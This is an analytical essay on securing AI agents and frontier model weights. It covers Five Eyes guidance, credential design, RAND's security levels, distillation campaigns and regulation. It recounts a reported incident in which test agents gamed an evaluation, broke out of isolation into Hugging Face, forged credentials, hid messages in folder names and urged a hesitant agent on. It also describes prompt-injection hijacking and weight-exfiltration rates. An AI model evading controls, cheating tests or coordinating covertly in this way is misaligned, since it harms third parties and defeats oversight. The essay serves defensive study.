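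The agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, and redundant agents to check each other's outputs. This advice is less convincing, because an attack that works on one agent may well work on another that runs on the same model. Gray Swan's competition showed that some attacks work even across models from different companies. The agencies also recommend filters for prompt injection, but they describe input controls as only a partial defence, which fits the evidence better.

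The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer readers to OWASP and MITRE ATLAS for threat modelling, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 top ten for language models focus on weaknesses in the models themselves and may omit attacks unique to agents. OWASP has a newer top ten for agentic applications, which the agencies list as further reading. A bank that based its threat model on the language model list should check it against the agentic one.

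### Agent identity and short-lived credentials

Many companies let a program log in with a *static key*, a long password stored in a settings file. The same key may work for months, and several agents may share it. If someone steals the key, the logs can't show whether a payment came from the thief or from one of the agents.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic key or certificate, and replacing static keys with credentials that expire when the job is finished. Suppose the bank has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices:

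1. The bank enters the agent in a register, with the role it may perform and a key that no other agent shares.
2. A cleaning company sends an invoice for £4,200, and the agent asks a central service for permission to pay it, proving its identity with its key.
3. The service checks the register and the bank's payment rules.
4. It issues a credential that lasts ten minutes and allows one payment of up to £4,200 to that company.
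5. The payment system checks the credential and makes the payment, after which the credential is worthless.

A thief who steals this credential can at worst pay the cleaning company. With the static key, the thief could have paid anyone.

This protects against impersonation but does much less against hijacking. If hidden text in an invoice tricks the agent into trying to pay a fraudster, the agent requests the credential with its real name and key. The central service will refuse only if its rules forbid the payment, for example because the fraudster is not an approved supplier. Expiry times limit how long a stolen credential works, and the rules in step 3 limit what a hijacked agent can do with a valid one.

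The central service also becomes a valuable target, because anyone who controls it can create whatever credentials they like.

### Agents that misbehave without an attacker

ISO/IEC 27090 focuses on deliberate attacks, and EN 304 223 calls for companies to identify who might attack a system and how. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents caused serious damage without anyone asking them to.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards, in isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and mostly apart from each other. In July they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

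The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answer because they believed the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the extra attacks did not improve their scores.

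This was an ordinary outside break-in for Hugging Face, and ordinary security standards apply to it. The attacker was OpenAI's own system, which a threat model limited to criminals, foreign states and dishonest employees would have left out.

The Five Eyes guidance covers this case most directly. Eleven days before the first agent left a note for the others, the agencies had warned, under behaviour risks, that agents may find loopholes, hide what they are doing and combine tools in unforeseen ways. But their passage on "rogue agents" is about agents that someone has compromised. The CSA's workflow maps are for finding places where "threat actors" could exploit a weakness, though human approval before a harmful action works whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. EN 304 223 requires systems to withstand "AI system failure", which an auditor could stretch to cover an agent that breaks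 out of its test. The standard's provision on limiting permissions also helps.

The table compares the incident with the closest Five Eyes advice.

| What happened | Closest advice | Why it might not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May, agents left each other notes in a store of software packages | Test whether agents can get past communication barriers | Testers try only the channels they think of |
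| Agents kept working on tasks they could not solve | Make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a human | An agent may not regard repeated failure as a reason to stop |
| Agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed online | Use credentials that expire | The credentials belonged to users of another company's service |
| Agents obtained a signing key and forged administrator credentials | Verify identity for every request | A forged credential can pass the check |
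| The intrusion continued until an alert on 19 July | Monitor everything agents do | A warning has to reach someone who understands it |

The last row concerns both people and software. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice the agents' behaviour for weeks. In its later account, OpenAI says one team saw some of the notes and the internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant those signs were. They had the package store rebuilt, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board by hiding messages in folder names.

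Taint tracing would have been a good way to think about the messages between these agents. When one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems without permission, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A careful designer would mark such a message as untrusted, like a stranger's email. But designers can trace data only along paths they have identified, and nobody would have identified folder names as one.

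The incident is weak evidence about how a bank's assistant would behave, because the models were unusually capable and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards while testing their hacking skills. Other cases involved more ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring of the agent's full sequence of actions.

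METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, scores each incident in its database *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to conceal this. METR found both in 25 cases. No agent in the cases it had collected had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR keeps adding cases, and later ones may differ. The findings so far support the Five Eyes advice to keep agents in environments where they cannot write to logs.

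Other companies can learn from such incidents only if they hear about them. Agents from OpenAI also made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this because it resembled incidents it had already shared. OpenAI then said it was "past time" to define standards for when and how to share incidents. ETSI had published its two specifications on AI incident reporting in March 2026, two months before the edits began, but they provide a common format and don't require anyone to file a report.

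### Should companies use agents only for low-risk tasks?

The Five Eyes agencies say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also advise considering simpler ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

Companies were already going further than that. The agencies themselves write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support "mission-critical capabilities". *Your AIs don't do what you want*, an essay about AI systems that cheat on their tasks, cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% a year earlier. Many of those agents may do very little, but the forecast suggests that a large number of companies had to decide which tasks were safe to hand over.

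There is a good case for caution, because participants hijacked every model in Gray Swan's competition and the agencies point out that existing tests of agents are unreliable. A company that can't measure how often its agent will fail can still choose work in which a failure does little harm. The rule is also simple enough for an organisation with no AI specialists to follow. The agencies present it as temporary, until security practices and standards mature, and recommend giving agents more access and autonomy gradually.

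But the agencies do not define "low-risk", so a company that wants to use an agent can usually justify calling the task low-risk. Much of their advice would also be unnecessary if everyone used agents only for low-risk tasks. They recommend human approval plus agreement among several agents for "high stakes actions", and special credentials for "high-impact" ones. The procurement agent in their example approves payments, which few people would describe as low-risk. The agencies probably expect many readers to ignore the limit, and it is sensible to give those readers some protection. But it would have been more helpful if they had said which controls a company needs before it may exceed the limit.

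Agents can also cause harm while doing harmless tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to simple text-sharing sites, where the agents exchanged more than 100 messages, including some to coordinate on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents with queries about FBI crime data sent tens of thousands of requests to a news page at Vanderbilt University and left a user's access key in a publicly readable log. Looking up public statistics is a very low-risk task, but the agents caused trouble because they could reach other people's websites.

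The advice is therefore more useful if a company applies it to an agent's permissions instead of its task. The bank can use the same worst-case test as for prompt injection, and add the harm an agent could do by finding its own shortcut. An agent that answers questions about interest rates passes if it can read only the bank's rate table, but not if it can also browse the web and send email. The procurement agent could pass if it could prepare payments but needed an employee to release them.

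## Theft of frontier models by states

Restricting an agent's permissions protects the systems around it, but not its weights, the file of parameters it runs on. For developers of *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time, the weights are the most valuable thing a thief could take. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights could avoid that expense and run the model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

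### What the baseline requires

EN 304 223 mentions model weights only in provision 5.2.1-4.2, where ETSI asks for "proportionate protections". Provision 5.2.2-2 requires developers that offer an API (the connection through which customers' programs use a model) to control attacks made through it. For example, they can limit how often a customer queries the model, which slows attempts to reverse engineer it.

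ETSI does not specify what kind of attacker either provision should protect against. One developer might plan for a student with a stolen password and another for a foreign intelligence service, and both could call their protections proportionate. None of the 72 provisions mentions vetting staff or guarding a building, although a state could bribe an employee or send someone inside.

### RAND's five security levels

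RAND's report defines five classes of attacker by resources and skill, and sets out a security level for each, with the measures needed to stop that class. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from frontier AI companies.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | A measure RAND adds at this level | Independent layers of security |
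|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of access to sensitive files | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
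| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | 8 |

To decide which measures belonged at each security level, RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, tampering with suppliers' equipment, and military takeover. Attackers have used the vast majority of them, though not necessarily against AI companies. Eight are probably feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker. Others are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

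Strong security in one category does not make up for weak security in another. If a developer encrypts a model's weights and guards its data centre but lets a bank run a copy on the bank's own machines, a thief could try to steal the weights from the bank instead.

RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5", the highest of its five security levels, "is currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Its experts agreed closely on the lower levels but not on the upper two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels therefore rest more on informed opinion than on tests, and RAND offers all five as a rough guide rather than a standard.

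### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top security level, SL5, into a specification. Its participants include AI lab decision-makers, data centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues), came out in March 2026 and assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is an overlay on the general NIST catalogue that NIST is adapting for its own AI overlays, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what SL5 adds.

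The draft puts all work on protected models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building and runs only tested and signed code. Staff may not bring in phones or other wireless devices, and only those who pass the strictest of five grades of vetting may enter unescorted. Enclaves cannot connect to each other directly, so a lab training one model across several sites might have to carry encrypted drives between them every day.

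Thiergart and colleagues intend this design mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The design would not suit the model behind a bank's assistant, which could not answer customers from a network with no outside connections.

The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and the threat models for commercial designs exclude physical attacks.

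Open questions include whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers, and whether encryption can secure long-distance links against a state. This draft does not overturn RAND's 2024 conclusion, but it gives labs a list of what to build and buy first.

The threat has also grown. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the top level and warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. Measures that RAND reserved for defence against states could then become necessary against criminals. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, although their first draft has no measures specifically against this.

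### How slowly can a model leave?

Both RAND and the Task Force rely on the size of the model file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. If hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the enclave, stealing the file takes at least as long as its size divided by that cap.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full file, 1 terabyte | Compressed to 4 bits per parameter |
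|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 6 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 58 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |

At 10 megabytes a second, the theft could be finished within a weekend. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would give the security team almost four months to notice. A thief who also has to hide among legitimate traffic would need longer, and at 1% of that cap the transfer would take more than 30 years. The last column shows why the cap should not be set too precisely, since a thief may accept a slightly worse model that takes half as long to transfer.

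This cap is a deterministic safeguard, like the bank's cap on payments. It works even if nobody detects the break-in, provided it is low enough that the model is obsolete by the time it has leaked. Four months may not be long enough for the model to become obsolete.

The cap also has to leave enough capacity for the model's normal work. Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Suppose a popular service produces a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each. Its answers alone would need 4 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the terabyte of weights in under three days. A lab using its model only for internal research could manage with far less capacity, especially if it kept the model's working notes inside the enclave and sent out only conclusions.

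This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about rate limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Either group could be right about a particular system, depending on how much output its model has to produce.

### What the cap cannot stop

A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so an insider can steal weights without using the network. The draft SL5 standard creates an opportunity for this by requiring large transfers between enclaves to travel on drives. But it also requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models, so a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit both or deceive one. An insider who maintains the cap could also raise it. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk but disagreed on how many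 people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others considered such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

The cap protects only the copies behind it. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. If a lab has ten enclaves with separate caps, a thief with access to all of them could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in a tenth of the time it would take from one.

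Some secrets are also too small for the cap to matter. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind a model, some of which a person could pass on in a brief conversation. Ten pages of notes could be copied out in well under a second at 100 kilobytes a second. A rival with those notes would still need computing power to train a model, but might need much less.

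### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction doesn't require a break-in. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do it with another lab's model by posing as an ordinary customer. The competitor doesn't get the parameter file, but its own model gains some of the stronger model's abilities.

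An output cap doesn't help here, because the model's answers are the product. A billion tokens of text also take up only about 4 gigabytes, or 1/250 of the terabyte in the example.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies, which together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic reported a much larger campaign later that year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

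| Company | Reported | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million | Software engineering, among others |

DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the possible reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced training data for a reasoning model. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Resellers supplied much of the access, and one ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

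OpenAI made a similar complaint in February. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

Query limits, ETSI's example of a control, look weak against a campaign like Alibaba's, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If the accounts shared the work evenly, each sent about 860 a day, or one every 100 seconds. A limit of one query a minute would delay a lone attacker on the bank's fraud screen by a week, but it would not have slowed any of these accounts at that rate. To detect such a campaign, a developer has to look for patterns across accounts, which EN 304 223 doesn't require.

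#### How strong is the evidence?

In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) backed the labs' claims in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named StepFun and Z.AI as well as the four companies in the table, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies say the campaigns "likely" had "Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than government direction. On this evidence, the campaigns are commercial copying that a state probably knew about, whereas RAND's upper levels concern operations that a state runs itself.

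Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Their list for Moonshot includes a model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek, about 1% of the February total, is weak evidence for calling distillation the core of that company's strategy, though Anthropic sees only the traffic to its own models.

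These problems don't refute the main charge. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it is not a neutral source. Fortune (2026) also reported a dispute over how to distinguish illicit distillation from standard industry practice.

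#### The response

Anthropic has built software that detects patterns of distillation and accounts acting together. It has tightened identity checks for educational, research and start-up accounts, which attackers exploited most often, and shares technical clues with other labs and cloud providers. The US agencies recommend similar steps, and also advise labs to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data.

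Secretly altering answers could hurt honest customers. EN 304 223 requires the bank to re-run security evaluations on a model it intends to use, which means sending many similar queries, perhaps from a new account. The agencies list heavy use from a new account as a warning sign. If the developer secretly altered the answers, the bank would be testing a different model from the one its customers get. Anthropic says it is designing its countermeasures to leave legitimate customers unaffected, but the bank has no way to check. Distillers may be better able to detect altered answers, since the agencies report that distillers already test answer quality for this purpose.

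### Which level the labs claim

No public table lists labs and their security levels. In a 2025 talk, the Task Force's co-lead described the levels as "not publicly stated anywhere" and offered only an estimate. RAND's 2026 report on know-how says most frontier developers "might already be implementing" many of the practices at the lower levels.

Labs publish security targets. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but left states that specifically target the company out of scope. Its measures included early limits on how fast data could leave. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matched RAND's levels to a model's abilities, from SL2 for some kinds of misuse up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. These are statements of intent, and neither company claimed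 to have reached SL5. The Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 suggests that nobody expects to reach it soon.

In its most recent statement, Anthropic admits that its security needed to improve. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation and describes the company's own steps. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as the sequel to a September essay calling for slower AI development. In a paragraph reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It therefore delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's weights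 and improve its alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

The timing makes sense because a model's weights become worth stealing early in training. Six weeks is enough to close known gaps, remove stray copies or cut the number of people with access, but far too short to build shielded buildings or wait for a new generation of chips. Amodei's paragraph gives no security level or class of attacker, so outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic raised its standard. He also writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even six weeks is a significant part of a company's lead.

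### What codes and laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, explains how providers can show that they comply. Signatories must state a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They can also name states, but the code does not set a required RAND level. It still goes further than EN 304 223, because a regulator can compare a provider's security measures with the attackers that provider named.

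California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum security standard, so a developer with modest plans can comply by describing them accurately. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves.

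EU and California rules differ most after a theft. Under the EU code, a signatory reports a serious breach involving stolen weights within five days of learning of it. Under California's SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a government quietly stole a model for its own research, the developer would probably not have to report it in California, where several leading labs are based.

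### Should a standard include a higher tier?

ETSI had good reasons to leave requirements for resisting state attackers out of EN 304 223. The standard covers bank fraud detectors and shop chatbots as well as frontier models, and few foreign governments would spend heavily to steal a fraud detector or a chatbot. Eight independent layers of security would cost more than most of the covered systems are worth. A small developer faced with such requirements would probably ignore the whole standard, including the inexpensive measures that would have helped.

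General security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation define its own needs. RAND considers this reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but not when a stolen model could help someone build a weapon, because most of the damage would fall on people who had no say in the company's budget. ETSI lets System Operators weigh the cost of controls against their own risk tolerance, which suits a bank's chatbot better than a model that a foreign state would spend a billion dollars to get.

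The two positions are compatible, because a separate tier for a few models would not change the baseline. *AI Integrity* (2026), which is mainly about hidden backdoors in models, proposes that NIST and CAISI write voluntary standards for frontier developers, with tiers that correspond to RAND's SL4 and SL5. A lab in a hurry could still decline to follow them, but customers, insurers and legislators would have a standard to refer to, which they currently lack.

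Deciding which models belong in the tier is hard. In the draft SL5 standard, each organisation sets the capability threshold above which a model needs protection. A lab could therefore adopt the strictest standard available and then conclude that none of its models had reached the threshold. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which should make it more practical, but someone other than the labs should set the threshold. The EU and California already decide which developers have extra duties based on the amount of computing power used in training, which is a crude measure of danger but one that a lab can't easily dispute.

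### Open-weight models

Keeping a model's weights secret has no purpose if anyone can download them. RAND excludes such models from its report and recommends weighing a model's risks before release, since nobody can recall it afterwards. A leak can also make weights permanently public. RAND says this has happened to at least one leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024.

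EN 304 223 sensibly limits the duty to protect weights to cases where they "could be confidential". The EU code similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already available to download.

Other protections still matter. Before release, a thief could steal the model, or an intruder could plant a backdoor that every later user would download. After release, users need the hashes that ETSI requires so they can check that their file is genuine. If the bank fine-tunes an open model on customer chats, the resulting weights are confidential again, even though most of the numbers in the file are public.

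The US agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights are open. If so, anyone, including a government, can now download some of the Anthropic model's capabilities without breaking into anything. Anthropic warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A lab that reached SL5 would still be exposed to extraction through every model it sold access to.
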